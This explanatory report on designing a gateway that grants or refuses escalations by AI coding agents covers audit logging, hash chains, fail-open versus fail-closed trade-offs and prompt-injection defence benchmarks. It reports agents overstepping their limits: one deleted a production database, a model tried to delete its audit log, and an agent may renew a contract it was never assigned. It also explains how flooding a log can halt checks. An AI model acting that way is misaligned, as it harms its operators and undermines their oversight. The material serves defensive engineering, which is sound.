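One option is for the agent to do the whole job in a replica of the production system, after which the deployment service repeats the steps that worked. This catches many faults before they reach customers. But a replica has no real payments or sale-day traffic, so a fault that charges customers twice might appear only in production. The replica also has to have no route to the production system. PocketOS's agent was working in a staging environment when it deleted the production database.

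Narrower credentials help whether or not the shop has a good copy. The production credentials already stay with the deployment service, and the shop can limit them to the checkout servers. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex removes secrets from the environment before the agent starts work. Claude Code can mask a credential by giving commands a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real value only in requests to approved hosts.

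Masking stops a command from copying the credential but not from misusing it at an approved host. If PocketOS had masked its Railway token and approved Railway's address, the agent could still have ordered the deletion, so the token's permissions must be narrow too. Masking can also fail open. If Claude Code does not find a secret where expected in a file, by default it warns the user and leaves the real file readable. A company can change that setting so that commands cannot read the file at all.

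The shop can also release in stages. If it installs the new code on one of the ten servers and customers are spread evenly across them, a fault reaches about a tenth of customers before anyone decides whether to continue. This works less well for anything the servers share. A faulty change to the customer database affects everyone at once, even if only one server has the new code.

Preparing for a halt also helps. In advice on industrial control systems, Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), recommends mapping the connections to vital systems and identifying where they could be cut. The online shop could decide in advance which connection to close if a release goes wrong, and include that decision in the rollback plan.

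None of these measures isolates the agent from production, so they cannot satisfy a precondition that requires such isolation. They can satisfy a narrower one, such as "the deployment job can reach only the deployment service, and the service can change only the checkout servers". The gateway can test part of this before each deployment by having the job try to connect to the customer database, and deny the request if the connection succeeds.

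## The audit check

Unlike the other preconditions, the audit channel does not limit what the agent can do. It is required because, without a record, an investigator could find the new code on the servers but could not show who authorised the deployment or under which rules. If the gateway kept working without its log, anyone planning abuse would also have a reason to disable the log first.

### When a record counts as complete

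Under AEGIS's principle of "audit as completion condition", a deployment is complete only when its record is durable enough to survive a crash or power cut. AEGIS Initiative argues that if logging is a side effect, it is among the first things to fail under heavy load or during an incident, when people most need the record.

The principle also holds that if the record cannot be written, "execution cannot conclude". The gateway can enforce this before the deployment starts. Afterwards, it can mark the deployment as incomplete, but customers are already using the new page.

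AEGIS Initiative gives two lists of required fields. The article on auditability lists eight: an identifier for the action, the actor, the capability used, the decision, the reason for it, the risk score, the policy version and the time. The audit protocol lists ten. It omits the identifier and the capability, and adds the operating mode, the threat level, the tools called with their inputs and outputs, the changes to the governance state, and references to what the agent produced.

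A company that follows both lists needs at least two records for each action, one of the decision and one of the result, because a tool has no output until it has run. The identifier is important because it links these records.

The articles also differ on routine work. While the audit channel is down, the one on deny-by-default forbids every action, but the one on auditability forbids only actions above a baseline risk. The coding agent might therefore be allowed to keep running tests in its sandbox under the second article but not the first. Both articles forbid escalations during the outage.

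### Hash chaining

A record is weak evidence if someone can change it unnoticed. AEGIS links its records in a hash chain so that changes show up. A hash function turns a text of any length into a code of fixed length, and even a small change to the text gives a different code. AEGIS uses SHA-256, a hash function for which nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code.

Each record contains the hash of the record before it. If Rₙ is the full text of record n, H is the hash function and pₙ is the code stored in record n, then:

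p₁ = null

pₙ = H(Rₙ₋₁) for n > 1

Here is a chain of three records for the checkout deployment, with invented four-character codes in place of real hashes:

| Record | Content | Stored hash of previous record | Hash of this record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The release manager approves the fix | null | a41f |
| 2 | The gateway allows the deployment | a41f | 9c07 |
| 3 | The deployment service reports ten servers updated | 9c07 | 52be |

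Suppose the fix charges customers twice, and the manager replaces her name in record 1 with a colleague's. The hash of record 1 changes to e830, but record 2 still contains the old hash, a41f. Anyone with a copy of the log can recompute the hashes and find the mismatch. If she deletes record 2 instead, record 3 contains a hash that matches no remaining record.

The chain can't detect every problem, however. No later record contains the hash of record 3, so she can change or delete that record without breaking the chain. If she can write to the whole log, she can also change record 1 and recompute every hash after it. The chain also can't reveal an event that nobody logged.

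*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway for AI agents that can help detect a complete rewrite of the records. The gateway runs on a separate machine from the agent and adds every authentication result and every decision on a tool call to a hash chain. The company can regularly copy the latest hash to an outside store that does not allow changes. If the shop had stored 52be there, the manager could not have altered any of the three records without detection. Records added since the last copy are not protected in this way, so a company that copies the hash once an hour could still lose an hour of evidence.

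Kodathala also provides a way to delete personal data while keeping a permanent log. The gateway stores sensitive content encrypted and can erase it later without deleting the row. The hashes cover a digest of the content, not the encrypted copy, so the chain still verifies after the content is erased.

The software passed all 58 of its unit tests, which cover edits to the chain, deletions and erasure. In a separate live test, a model tried to delete the audit log and the gateway blocked it. Kodathala's main experiments tested the access policy, not the log. In those experiments, the gateway blocked every dangerous call that 15 models attempted.

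The gateway verifies each user's messages with a secret key that it shares with that user, so it could have forged a message itself. As Kodathala acknowledges, the company that runs the gateway can therefore rely on the log, but an outsider who distrusts that company cannot. If the shop expects to show its records to a court or a regulator, each approver should sign with a private key that the gateway does not hold.

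### Before and after the action

The safest order is to record the intent, act, and then record the outcome. AEGIS uses this order when a system changes its operating mode. The gateway writes the log entry first, and if that write fails, the system stays in its old mode.

For the checkout deployment, the consequences of a log failure depend on when it happens:

| When the log fails | State of the servers | What the log contains | What the shop can do |
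|---|---|---|---|
| Before the intent record | Old code | Nothing about the deployment | Refuse the deployment |
| Between the intent record and the installation | Old code | The intent | Stop, if the gateway notices in time |
| During the installation | A mixture of old and new code | The intent | Finish or undo the installation |
| After the installation, before the outcome record | New code | The intent | Record the outcome late, or undo the installation |

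Only a failure in the first row is certain to cause a refusal. A test entry written a minute earlier shows only that the channel worked then, so writing the intent record itself is a better test. The deployment service should not start until it has confirmation that this record is durable. If confirmation never arrives, the service should refuse, even though the record may have been saved.

This order guarantees one thing:

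deployment started → intent record exists

The reverse does not hold, because in the last three rows the log contains the same intent record and no outcome, although the servers are in three different states. An operator therefore has to inspect the servers before anyone repeats the action. Retrying a refund without checking could pay the customer twice.

If logging fails after an irreversible action, such as sending an email, a denial comes too late to undo the action, and no rule can close the gap in the log. The shop may be able to reconstruct what happened from the mail server's own record, but it should label the entry as reconstructed. AEGIS Initiative calls for clear labels on incomplete records.

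Even a reversible action can be hard to undo, because restoring the old checkout code is also a production change. If the gateway requires a new audit record for that change and the audit channel is still down, the rule blocks the rollback. The shop can avoid this by including the rollback in the original request, so that the approval and the intent record already cover it.

If an action only changes a database and its audit record is in the same database, a single transaction can remove the gap by saving both or neither. But NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US standards institute, includes an option to keep audit records on a physically separate system, so that an intruder who takes over one system does not also control the other. An organization that chooses this option can no longer use the simple transaction.

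Even a healthy log will occasionally fail to write a record. Tannenbaum sets a target of at least 99.99 per cent successful audit writes for the AEGIS engine, which still allows up to one failure in 10,000. The engine writes its record before it returns a decision, so it can refuse the request if that write fails. The outcome record comes later, when it is too late to refuse.

Kodathala's gateway also adds its decision to the chain before it returns an answer. Kodathala does not say what happens if that write fails, and describes no test of that case. If the gateway returned an error or nothing, the result would depend on whether the agent's software treated this as a refusal. Kodathala reports that a decision, including two database writes, takes at most 0.03 milliseconds. Disks usually need longer than that to confirm that data would survive a power cut, so the figure probably does not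 include a durable write.

### Older rules for a failed log

Long before AI agents, security engineers disagreed about how a system should respond when logging fails. The relevant safeguard in the NIST catalogue, AU-5, which CSF Tools' *AU-5* reproduces in full, requires an organisation to alert designated people within a set time and take whatever further action it has chosen. The organisation may choose to shut down the system, overwrite the oldest records, stop producing records, or do nothing beyond the alert.

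AU-5 has five optional enhancements:

1. A warning when storage reaches a set percentage of its capacity.
2. Real-time alerts for chosen kinds of failure.
3. Limits on network traffic that reflect how much the log can store.
4. A full or partial shutdown, or a reduced mode of operation, "unless an alternate audit logging capability exists".
5. An alternate way of logging.

NIST's baseline for high-impact systems includes the first two enhancements. None of its baselines includes the other three, so a shutdown is optional even for high-impact systems. NIST suggests a partial shutdown or a reduced mode when stopping the core business would be excessive. The AEGIS rule resembles a reduced mode because it refuses new escalations but leaves the servers running. But it is stricter than AU-5 because the company must refuse.

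FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, chose a very different response. Cloudaware's *AU-5 Response to Audit Logging Process Failures (L)(M)(H)* reproduces its version of AU-5 for high-impact systems, in which the further action after a logging failure is to overwrite the oldest record. The service keeps running and new events still reach the log, but old evidence is lost.

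The Windows setting "Audit: Shut down system immediately if unable to log security audits" is off by default, according to *Audit*, Microsoft's guide to the setting. If an administrator enables it and Windows cannot log a security event for any reason, the system stops and displays an error. This usually happens because the log is full and its settings prevent overwriting.

Advice about this setting conflicts. STIG Viewer (2015), which publishes the US military's configuration rules, recommends enabling it "unless availability is an overriding concern". An older, now deprecated check in Tenable's *Ensure 'Audit* follows the Center for Internet Security in requiring it to be off. Tenable's *Monterey* includes a rule from a NIST project that Apple computers must shut down if they cannot audit events.

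On Linux, the administrator of the audit program chooses what happens when the disk fills up. The options in man.cx's *auditd.conf* manual include halting the computer and restricting it to a single user. The "suspend" option stops the audit program from writing records but leaves the computer running. Under the manual's notes for high-security systems, access must be denied if no audit trail can be created, so "suspend" would be the wrong choice there.

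Software may keep running even when a rule requiring it to shut down is enabled. An entry in MongoDB's issue tracker quotes a requirement that a database stop processing if auditing fails, so that no transaction goes unlogged. A related entry, now closed, reports that the database server did not shut down when it could not write to its log. A company should test its own gateway by deliberately making the log fail.

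### Recording a refusal when the log is down

AEGIS requires a record of every denial, including one caused by a dead audit channel, but the gateway cannot write to that channel. The refusal is still safe because nothing has happened on the production servers, and the shop loses only the record that someone made the request.

That information can still matter because AEGIS Initiative treats repeated denials of the same agent as a sign that the agent keeps trying to exceed its authority. If the shop doesn't record denials during an outage, an attacker can disable the log and then probe the gateway without adding to that pattern.

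The gateway therefore needs a second, simpler place to record such refusals. It could keep a count on its own disk and alert an operator by a route that does not depend on the audit channel. When the channel recovers, the gateway can add one entry to the main chain that lists the start and end of the outage, the number of refusals and the agents involved.

Windows does something similar on a very small scale. According to Microsoft's *CrashOnAuditFail*, when a failed audit halts the system, Windows stores the value 2 in its settings, outside the security log, to record the halt. Only administrators can then log on until one fixes the problem and resets the value to 1.

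### Filling the log to stop the work

If work must stop when the log fails, an attacker can stop it by attacking the log. Microsoft warns that its setting to shut down a server when logging fails turns a repudiation threat, in which someone can deny having done something, into a denial-of-service threat. An attacker can generate so many security events that the server shuts down. The shutdown is abrupt and may damage data beyond repair.

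If the log filled up, AEGIS would block every escalation, including an urgent security fix, though it would not crash the shop's servers. An agent could fill the log without any special permission, since even its denied requests produce records.

Suppose a faulty agent sends 100 requests a second, and each adds a 2-kilobyte record to the log. The log grows by about 17 gigabytes a day, so a disk with 100 gigabytes free fills in nearly six days. If the agent attaches a megabyte of text to each request and the gateway stores it in full, the disk fills in about 17 minutes. Storing only a hash of large inputs, as Oswal and Cadeddu do with complete requests, removes most of this risk.

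A limit on requests helps only if it applies before the gateway writes a record. Kodathala's gateway counts only allowed calls towards its limits, so that rejected requests cannot use up the budget for legitimate ones. But each denied call adds a row to the chain, so these limits do not slow a flood of denied calls. The third enhancement of AU-5 is closer to what the shop needs, because it lets a system reject or delay excess traffic. The gateway could also combine identical refusals into one record with a count.

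Overwriting old records would keep the work going, but it would let an attacker misuse the agent and then flood the log until the evidence disappeared. AEGIS prevents this by making its log append-only.

Reserving space is safer. The Linux manual recommends keeping enough free space to record what administrators do when the disk is nearly full. The shop's gateway could likewise reserve space for the outcome whenever it writes an intent record, so that a flood during the deployment cannot stop it from recording that outcome.

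### The local buffer

Tannenbaum's engine specification makes an exception to denial if a "write-behind buffer" is healthy. This buffer stores records temporarily and sends them to the main log later. The fourth enhancement of AU-5 has much the same exception.

Whether the buffer weakens the rule depends mainly on where it keeps the records. If it keeps them only in memory, a crash after the deployment destroys them, leaving the unrecorded action that the rule was meant to prevent. Tannenbaum also requires audit writes to be durable before the engine returns success. If that applies to the buffer, memory alone is not enough. A disk file may not be enough either, because Linux's audit program does not by default wait for each record to reach the disk. Its manual recommends stricter settings for high-security systems.

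The specification does not define "healthy". A reasonable definition would require the following:

- The intent record is on disk before the action starts, and there is room for the outcome.
- The buffer contains every required field. NIST lets an alternate log provide only part of the normal function, but AEGIS treats a record with missing fields as incomplete.
- The buffer has its own hash chain, and its final hash goes into the main log when the channel recovers.
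- An operator receives an alert at once, and the gateway returns to denial after a fixed time. Otherwise the main log could stay broken for weeks while work continued as usual.

Under these conditions, the gateway still takes no action without a durable record, so the buffer preserves the main purpose of the rule. But the records are weaker evidence until they leave the machine, because an intruder who controls the gateway could rewrite the whole buffer and recompute its hashes, and the shop would have no outside copy to compare it with.

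The shop could accept that risk for a checkout deployment at Level 3 but require the main log for Level 4 changes, such as a new list of people who may approve releases. At Level 5, local storage may be the only option because of isolation.

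## What denial costs in outages and blocked work

A buffer can stand in for a broken audit channel, but the gateway also refuses an escalation if any of its other checks is down. Suppose the shop's gateway relies on four services: one confirms authority, one classifies risk, one tests isolation and one writes the audit record. If each is available 99.9 per cent of the time and they fail independently, the probability that all four are working at a given moment is:

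0.999⁴ ≈ 0.996

The gateway refuses every escalation for about 35 of the 8,760 hours in a year, although no single service is down for more than nine hours. If the services share a database and always fail together, the total falls to just under nine hours.

Thirty-five hours of outages could mean 2,100 one-minute interruptions, which developers would hardly notice, or a single outage of about a day and a half in which nobody can install a security fix. Urgent requests probably run into outages more often than the average request does, because the fault that breaks a check may also break the checkout page that someone urgently needs to fix.

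Slow checks also block requests. In AEGIS, an evaluation that takes too long must fail closed, and Tannenbaum sets the default limit at 250 milliseconds. His latency targets require 99 per cent of decisions within 150 milliseconds but don't cover the slowest 1 per cent. An engine could therefore meet every target while one request in 100 timed out, which is more than twice the share lost to the four outages.

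The usual remedy is redundancy. If the shop runs two independent copies of each service and needs only one, each pair is down one millionth of the time, which adds up to about two minutes of downtime a year across all four pairs. But real copies tend to share software, settings and data. If one failure in ten hits both copies at once, the total rises to about three and a half hours.

### When a refusal costs more than a grant

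Let p be the probability that an action would do harm, H the cost of wrongly granting it and B the cost of wrongly refusing it. Granting costs pH on average. Refusing costs (1 − p)B, because a refusal is a mistake only if the action was harmless. Granting is cheaper if pH < (1 − p)B, which rearranges to:

p < B / (B + H)

The shop can reverse the checkout fix. The faulty page loses $500 of sales an hour, and an operator needs four hours to repair the broken check, so B is $2,000. If the new code is bad, the shop restores the old page and refunds some customers, so H is $6,000. The threshold is 2,000/8,000, or 25 per cent. If 5 per cent of such deployments go wrong, granting costs $300 on average and refusing costs $1,900. If the repair takes only half an hour, B falls to $250 and the threshold to 4 per cent. Refusing is then slightly cheaper at the same 5 per cent failure rate.

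Suppose the agent asks to delete what it takes to be an old copy of the customer database. If it is right, refusing costs $500 in storage fees. If the copy is the only one, granting the request causes an irreversible loss of $1 million. Refusing is therefore cheaper on average when the chance of a mistake is above 500/1,000,500, or about 1 in 2,000. If 1 per cent of such requests are mistaken, granting one costs $10,000 on average and refusing one costs $495.

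A threshold that low is also hard to use. The shop would need about 6,000 comparable deletions without a harmful one to be 95 per cent confident that the risk is below 1 in 2,000. Eleven harmless deployments would be enough for the same confidence that the risk is below 25 per cent.

Under the strict rule on escalation, the agent refuses whenever a precondition is unmet, regardless of these figures, as if the threshold were zero. That is close to the right answer for the deletion, and it requires no estimates. For the checkout fix, it could cost the shop $1,600 each time. However, the 5 per cent comes from deployments that passed every check, and p may be higher without a valid approval or risk classification. H may also be higher if isolation or an audit record is missing, because damage can spread further and take longer to trace. Still, p would have to rise fivefold before refusing became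 the cheaper choice during a four-hour repair.

The shop can also move an action from one group to the other. Railway did this after the PocketOS deletion, when it made deletions by programs reversible for 48 hours. If a similar delay cut the loss from a mistaken deletion to $10,000, the threshold would rise to nearly 5 per cent, provided somebody noticed the mistake in time.

### Google Cloud, June 2025

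On 12 June 2025, a fault in a policy check disrupted Google Cloud worldwide. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's full incident report. Google checks that each request to its cloud services is authorised and within policy and quota (a limit on use). A program called Service Control is at the core of the system that makes these checks.

Two weeks earlier, Google had added a quota check to Service Control without proper error handling. The faulty code did not run during the gradual rollout because only a certain kind of policy change would trigger it. On 12 June, such a change arrived with blank fields, and Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control ran separately in each region, but every region received the same bad data, so it crashed repeatedly in all of them.

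Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished switching off the faulty path within 40. Recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes in one of the largest regions because the restarting programs overloaded the database they shared. TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025), based on Google's preliminary notice, reports that the disruption lasted three hours. Ventrata, a Google customer, had trouble with checkout orders and payments.

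Google then promised to make Service Control fail open by dividing it into separate parts, so that the program can still serve requests if one of the checks fails. A quota check that fails open lets some customers exceed their limits for a while, which does modest harm. An authorisation check that fails open could let strangers read other people's data. Google did not distinguish between the two in its promise, although the check that failed was a quota check.

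Google also promised to roll out global policy data in stages. For redundant policy engines, this may matter more than whether they fail open or closed, because it gives engineers time to notice a bad policy before it reaches every copy.

### Cloudflare, November and December 2025

Cloudflare runs a network between websites and their visitors that speeds up traffic and filters out attacks. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file that its bot detector reads. According to Cloudflare's incident report (2025), the detector could handle at most 200 features, or traits that help tell bots from people. The new file exceeded that limit, which crashed the software that routes traffic. Core traffic was largely back after about three hours, though Cloudflare later put the main failure at about two hours and ten minutes.

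Cloudflare was running two versions of that software. The newer one returned errors to visitors. The older one let traffic through but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, which marks the visitor as a likely bot, so websites with rules against bots blocked many real people. The older version had in effect failed open, but the customers' rules turned its default score into a refusal. A gateway that replaces a missing risk score with a number could likewise block a safe action or allow a dangerous one, depending on how the next rule uses that number.

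On 5 December, Cloudflare was trying to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a widely used programming framework. Its engineers turned off an internal testing tool with a kill switch, a control for quickly disabling a misbehaving rule. They had never used the switch on that type of rule, and doing so exposed an old programming error. According to Cloudflare (2025), the resulting failure lasted about 25 minutes and affected websites that accounted for about 28 per cent of its web traffic.

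Here the safeguard triggered the failure. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) defends kill switches but notes that every reliability feature adds complexity, which creates new ways to fail. Spare policy engines and stored decisions carry the same risk.

After the December outage, Cloudflare announced "fail-open" error handling for the critical parts of its network. If a configuration file is corrupt, the system should log the error and return to a known good state, or pass traffic without a score. Cloudflare said some services would probably let customers choose whether to fail open or closed.

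In its finished design, Cloudflare uses the last known good configuration where it can, a policy it calls "fail stale". Where it can't, its teams have decided case by case whether reduced service is better than none. The bot detector would reject an unreadable file and keep the old one. It would let traffic through only if the old file were missing too.

Refusals also slowed the repair. Cloudflare says in *Code Orange*, the recovery plan it published in December 2025, that its own security systems kept staff from reaching tools they needed in both outages. It has since built backup authorisation paths, a form of emergency override, for 18 important services.

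### Why web traffic can fail open

For a public web page, the threshold for turning visitors away is high. Suppose a real visitor is worth 50 cents to the shop on average, and an unwanted bot costs it one cent in server time. If the bot detector is down, the shop should serve everyone unless bots make up more than 0.50/0.51, or 98 per cent, of visitors. A shop that relies on Cloudflare to block attacks on a known flaw in its software could lose much more by letting in a bad visitor, so its H is much larger and it might prefer to close.

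Escalations are rarer than website visits, and one bad grant can expose the whole customer database. Most escalations can wait an hour, while a visitor who sees an error page may buy elsewhere. When an escalation is refused, the shop stays open and the agent can keep working in its sandbox. A website usually has its own login behind the bot detector, but the gateway may be the last check before the production credentials. If the gateway failed open, an attacker who could overload it would get access to everything it protects.

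A closer parallel from the November outage is Cloudflare Access, which checks people's identity before they can open an organisation's applications. Most login attempts failed for over an hour and a half. Cloudflare emphasised that nobody whose login failed reached the application, and none of the repairs it listed would let unidentified users in next time.

Rolling back faulty code is still an exception, because each hour of delay raises B and returning to tested code usually has a low p.

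### Reusing a recent check

People who had already logged in through Access could keep working during the November outage because their sessions stayed valid. The shop's gateway can similarly keep working through a short outage by storing successful checks. If it confirms the agent's credential every minute and lets each result stand for 15 minutes, an outage of up to 14 minutes blocks nothing. Cloudflare's December outage lasted about ten minutes longer than that.

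In return, a stolen credential may keep working for up to 15 minutes after the shop revokes it. At the earlier rate of one change every eight hours, a 15-minute-old result has about a 3 per cent chance of being out of date. That risk may be acceptable for a deployment the shop can reverse, but hardly for a deletion.

The results of some checks should not be stored. Approval of one version of the code does not cover the next, and the audit channel has to accept a new record for each action. The gateway also should not store refusals caused by a fault, or it will keep refusing after the fault is fixed.

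If a new policy file is unreadable, Cloudflare's approach would keep the previous one in force. If the shop's unreadable file were the one forbidding deployments on the day of the big sale, the gateway would still allow them. AEGIS instead denies everything except emergency capabilities when its policies are corrupt. A compromise would keep the old policy for work inside the sandbox and refuse escalations until someone repairs the file.

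Recovery can bring a second round of refusals. Cloudflare's customers again had trouble logging in to its control panel between 14:40 and 15:30, when a backlog of attempts and retries overwhelmed it. A gateway that denies requests and relies on agents to resubmit them can face the same surge, because every refused agent may try again as soon as the gateway returns. Google's remedy is "randomized exponential backoff", in which each program waits a random time before retrying and increases the range of possible waits after every failure.

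### How restrictions affect agents' work

Even when every service is up, restrictions can stop an agent from finishing legitimate work. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured this with 12 current models on 89 programming tasks. Each model tried each task three times under each of three policies:

- In the control condition, the agent had full administrative rights, an open network and a writable file system.
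- Under the middle policy, it lost only its administrative rights.
- Under the strictest policy, it could also reach only listed network addresses and write only to a small part of the file system.

Under the strictest policy, success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points across all 12 agents, and the cost per task rose by 16 to 167 per cent. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success and the largest rise in cost, while Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest drop in success and a cost increase of only 21 per cent. With three attempts per task and no error margins, small differences between models mean little.

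The loss of administrative rights accounted for much of the drop in the two models for which Davidovich and colleagues give all three results. GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 71.9 per cent to 56.6 under the middle policy and to 53.9 under the strictest. Grok 4.5 fell from 82.0 per cent to 73.0 under the middle policy but did slightly better under the strictest, at 74.9.

Seven of the tasks were impossible under the strictest policy because each required something the policy forbids. They make up 7.9 per cent of the set, so they could explain all of Grok's loss but less than half of Claude Sonnet 5's. The rest of Sonnet 5's loss came from tasks that were still possible. Agents typically ran out of time or finished with a wrong answer instead of stopping early. The original scoring also counted a few valid solutions as failures.

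Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, and they saw each one as an ordinary error, such as a failed connection. They might waste less time if the gateway's error messages identified what was missing, but Davidovich and colleagues did not test this or measure attacks.

### What the lost work buys

Other experiments measure both attacks and lost work. Most use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does everyday jobs, such as paying bills or booking travel, while reading text that contains an attacker's instructions. "Task success" below refers to runs without an attack.

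*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculates results for several defences from AgentDojo's published logs, using 76 tasks and a model from May 2024. A classifier that looks for planted instructions cut the attack success rate to 7.9 per cent, but task success fell from 67.1 to 42.1 per cent. Another defence, a tool filter, has a model read the task before the agent starts and choose the only tools the agent will get. It reduced attack success further, to 6.5 per cent, while task success was 69.7 per cent, about the same as with no defence.

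*CT0* (2026) reports a similar contrast between two guards that screen an agent's actions. One cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64, but completed tasks also fell, from 23 to 13 out of 32. With the other, 2 attacks succeeded and the agent completed one fewer task. A third guard, which used fixed text patterns, blocked every attack, but its agent completed only 18 of 64 legitimate tasks while under attack, compared with 42 for an unguarded agent.

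In *SPA* (2026), the agent first writes a plan, and the system can refuse any plan that passes untrusted data to a sensitive tool. If a supplier's email contains a bank account number, for example, such a check may block payment to that account, even if the agent's job is to pay the supplier. The check reduced successful attacks from four in 949 to none, but it also reduced task success from 53 to 29 per cent.

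| Source | Restriction | Task success, before and after | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* | Attack classifier | 67.1% → 42.1% | 7.9% with the classifier |
| The same | Tool filter | 67.1% → 69.7% | 6.5% with the filter |
| *CT0* | Weaker guard | 23 → 13 of 32 | 16 → 4 of 64 |
| *CT0* | Better guard | 23 → 22 of 32 | 16 → 2 of 64 |
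| *SPA* | Data-flow check | 53% → 29% | 4 → 0 of 949 |
| Kodathala | Strict allowlist | 100% → 80% | 0 → 0 of 20 |

The rows cover different models and tasks, so results are comparable only within a row. In two rows, almost no attacks succeeded even without the restriction. Kodathala's models resisted every attack in the test without the allowlist, and adding it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient.

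That one wrong refusal accounts for the whole loss in Kodathala's test. In *SPA*, refusals explain most of the loss. Without the check, about 81 per cent of runs got as far as carrying out the plan, compared with 37 per cent with it. The check itself stopped about 53 per cent. The other results do not separate wrong refusals from other failures.

Task success also varies among older systems. Davidovich and colleagues, summarising results from 2025, report that CaMeL, which enforces a fixed security policy, lost several points of task success and used 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process). Progent, which limits each tool call, largely kept its task success.

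A restriction can cause few outages and block little legitimate work, yet still miss attacks that resemble the user's task. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded despite its access rules in 18 of 609 pairings of a task and an attack. In 14 of those 18, the attacker wanted the same type of action as the user, such as a change to a scheduled payment. A tool filter also misses this kind of attack, because an agent that needs the payment tool for one bill can also use it to pay a thief.

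All of these experiments either limit an agent's permissions from the start or screen its actions. None tests a case where an agent asks for more authority and is refused because a precondition is unmet, so the size of the loss under the AEGIS rule is still unknown.

### Checks before the work starts

A refusal wastes less work if it comes before the agent starts. If the coding agent is not entitled to request a deployment, the shop should find out before the agent spends two hours on the fix. The gateway could check authority, isolation and the audit channel when the developer assigns the task, then check them again before the deployment. Passing the early check would not authorize the deployment, but if the check failed, the gateway could return the task to the developer right away.

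Davidovich and colleagues ran such a check before each trial to confirm that every restriction was active, and started the trial only if it was. They also replayed the benchmark's own solutions under the strictest policy. Fifty of the 89 still worked, and the researchers found another permitted solution for 32 more. The shop could test a new policy the same way, by replaying last month's deployments against it. Any deployment that fails is either legitimate work that the policy would wrongly refuse or one that relied on an old permission nobody should have had.

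Replays will miss some cases, so the time needed to correct a policy also matters. At Microsoft, Malik and colleagues cut the median time for a policy change from 5.3 days to 0.8 by letting the team that owns each tool maintain its rules. The system wrongly denies one or two operations a day. If each stays blocked until someone changes a policy, and those times are typical, the shorter wait reduces the number of operations blocked at any one time from about seven to about one. But every team then needs enough security knowledge to write sound rules.

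### Checks that people switch off

People may respond to refusals by removing the check. Suppose a strict gateway stops 99 per cent of harmful requests, but 30 per cent of developers turn it off. It then stops about 69 per cent overall. A looser gateway that stops 90 per cent, and that only 5 per cent of developers turn off, stops about 86 per cent overall. These rates are invented. Real ones are hard to find because vendors that could count disabled checks rarely publish the figures.

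The available evidence is anecdotal. After Cloudflare's November outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for companies that had improvised workarounds: who approved emergency routing changes, whether staff moved work to personal devices or unapproved services, and whether anyone set up new accounts "just for now" that are still in use. Such workarounds can leave security gaps that last much longer than a half-day outage.

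Coarse permissions create a similar pressure even without an outage. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to add one event to a calendar. With all-or-nothing access, the user must also let it read, change and delete every other event. The permission check is still on, but it blocks very little because the grant is so broad.

AC4A lets applications define smaller permissions, such as creating events on one day. When the agent makes a call, the system starts with the permissions the call needs and subtracts those the user has granted. It allows the call only if nothing remains:

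needed − granted = ∅

Whatever remains also describes exactly what is missing, so the user can grant only that. Sharma and Grossman demonstrate the system with case studies, including a flight booking, but leave open whether people would choose narrow permissions if they had the option. Choosing takes effort, so a user who has to approve ten small permissions may well prefer to approve one large one.

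### Different failure behaviour for different actions

Tannenbaum's specification sets most failure behaviour by component, but the consequences of a wrong decision depend mostly on the action. Malik and colleagues already vary permissions by action in normal operation. Permission to read lasts indefinitely, permission to change configurations lasts at most eight hours, and approval for a production write covers a single operation.

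The shop could extend that idea to times when a check is down:

| Type of action | What the gateway does if a check is down | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tests inside the sandbox | Continues under the last valid policy | The sandbox limits the harm |
| Return to a tested version, approved in advance | Allows it and records it locally | Refusal may prolong the harm |
| New deployment that the shop can reverse | Accepts recent stored results for authority and risk, then refuses | A short delay is cheap and a long one is not |
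| Deletion, payment or change to the list of approvers | Refuses at once | Nobody may be able to undo a wrong grant |

This approach is looser than the AEGIS Constitution, under which even the sandbox tests would stop if the gateway could not complete its evaluation. The looser approach keeps the strict rule where H is largest and relaxes it where refusing protects little.

The scheme depends on correct labels. The policy engine cannot classify operations while it is down, so the deployment service needs a stored list of which operations belong in which row. An unlisted operation should go in the last row. The agent must not influence the label, because a misled agent could describe a deletion as a rollback. Operations on the list also need narrow definitions. For example, "restore release 41 on the checkout servers" is safe to approve in advance, but "undo recent changes" could cover almost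 anything.

Tannenbaum requires tests in which engineers disable the policy engine, the risk engine and the audit system. The shop could run each test once for every row of the table. With the policy engine off, allowing a deletion is an obvious fault, and so is refusing to restore the old checkout page.

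## Human approval and emergency override

The release manager's approval is one of the preconditions for the checkout deployment, so it cannot stand in for another that has failed.

Let H be true if a person with enough authority has approved, and let C₁ to Cₙ be the other preconditions. The rule is:

grant = H ∧ C₁ ∧ … ∧ Cₙ

If the manager could also approve requests whose other checks had failed, the formula would shrink to this:

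grant = H

The gateway might still run the other checks, but their results would only be advice to the manager.

### Approval that supplies what is missing

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives an example in which approval is the right remedy. A company's agent processes invoices and notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. It tries to renew the subscription to keep processing invoices. The company's rules may allow the vendor and the amount, but renewal means signing a contract, and nobody gave the agent that job. An employee would recognise a new commitment and ask, and a conventional program would stop because no rule covered the case, but an agent may infer that renewal is part of its task.

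A finance manager can give the renewal the authority it lacks by approving it. But if the payment system also cannot write its audit record, letting the payment through because she approved it would bypass that second precondition.

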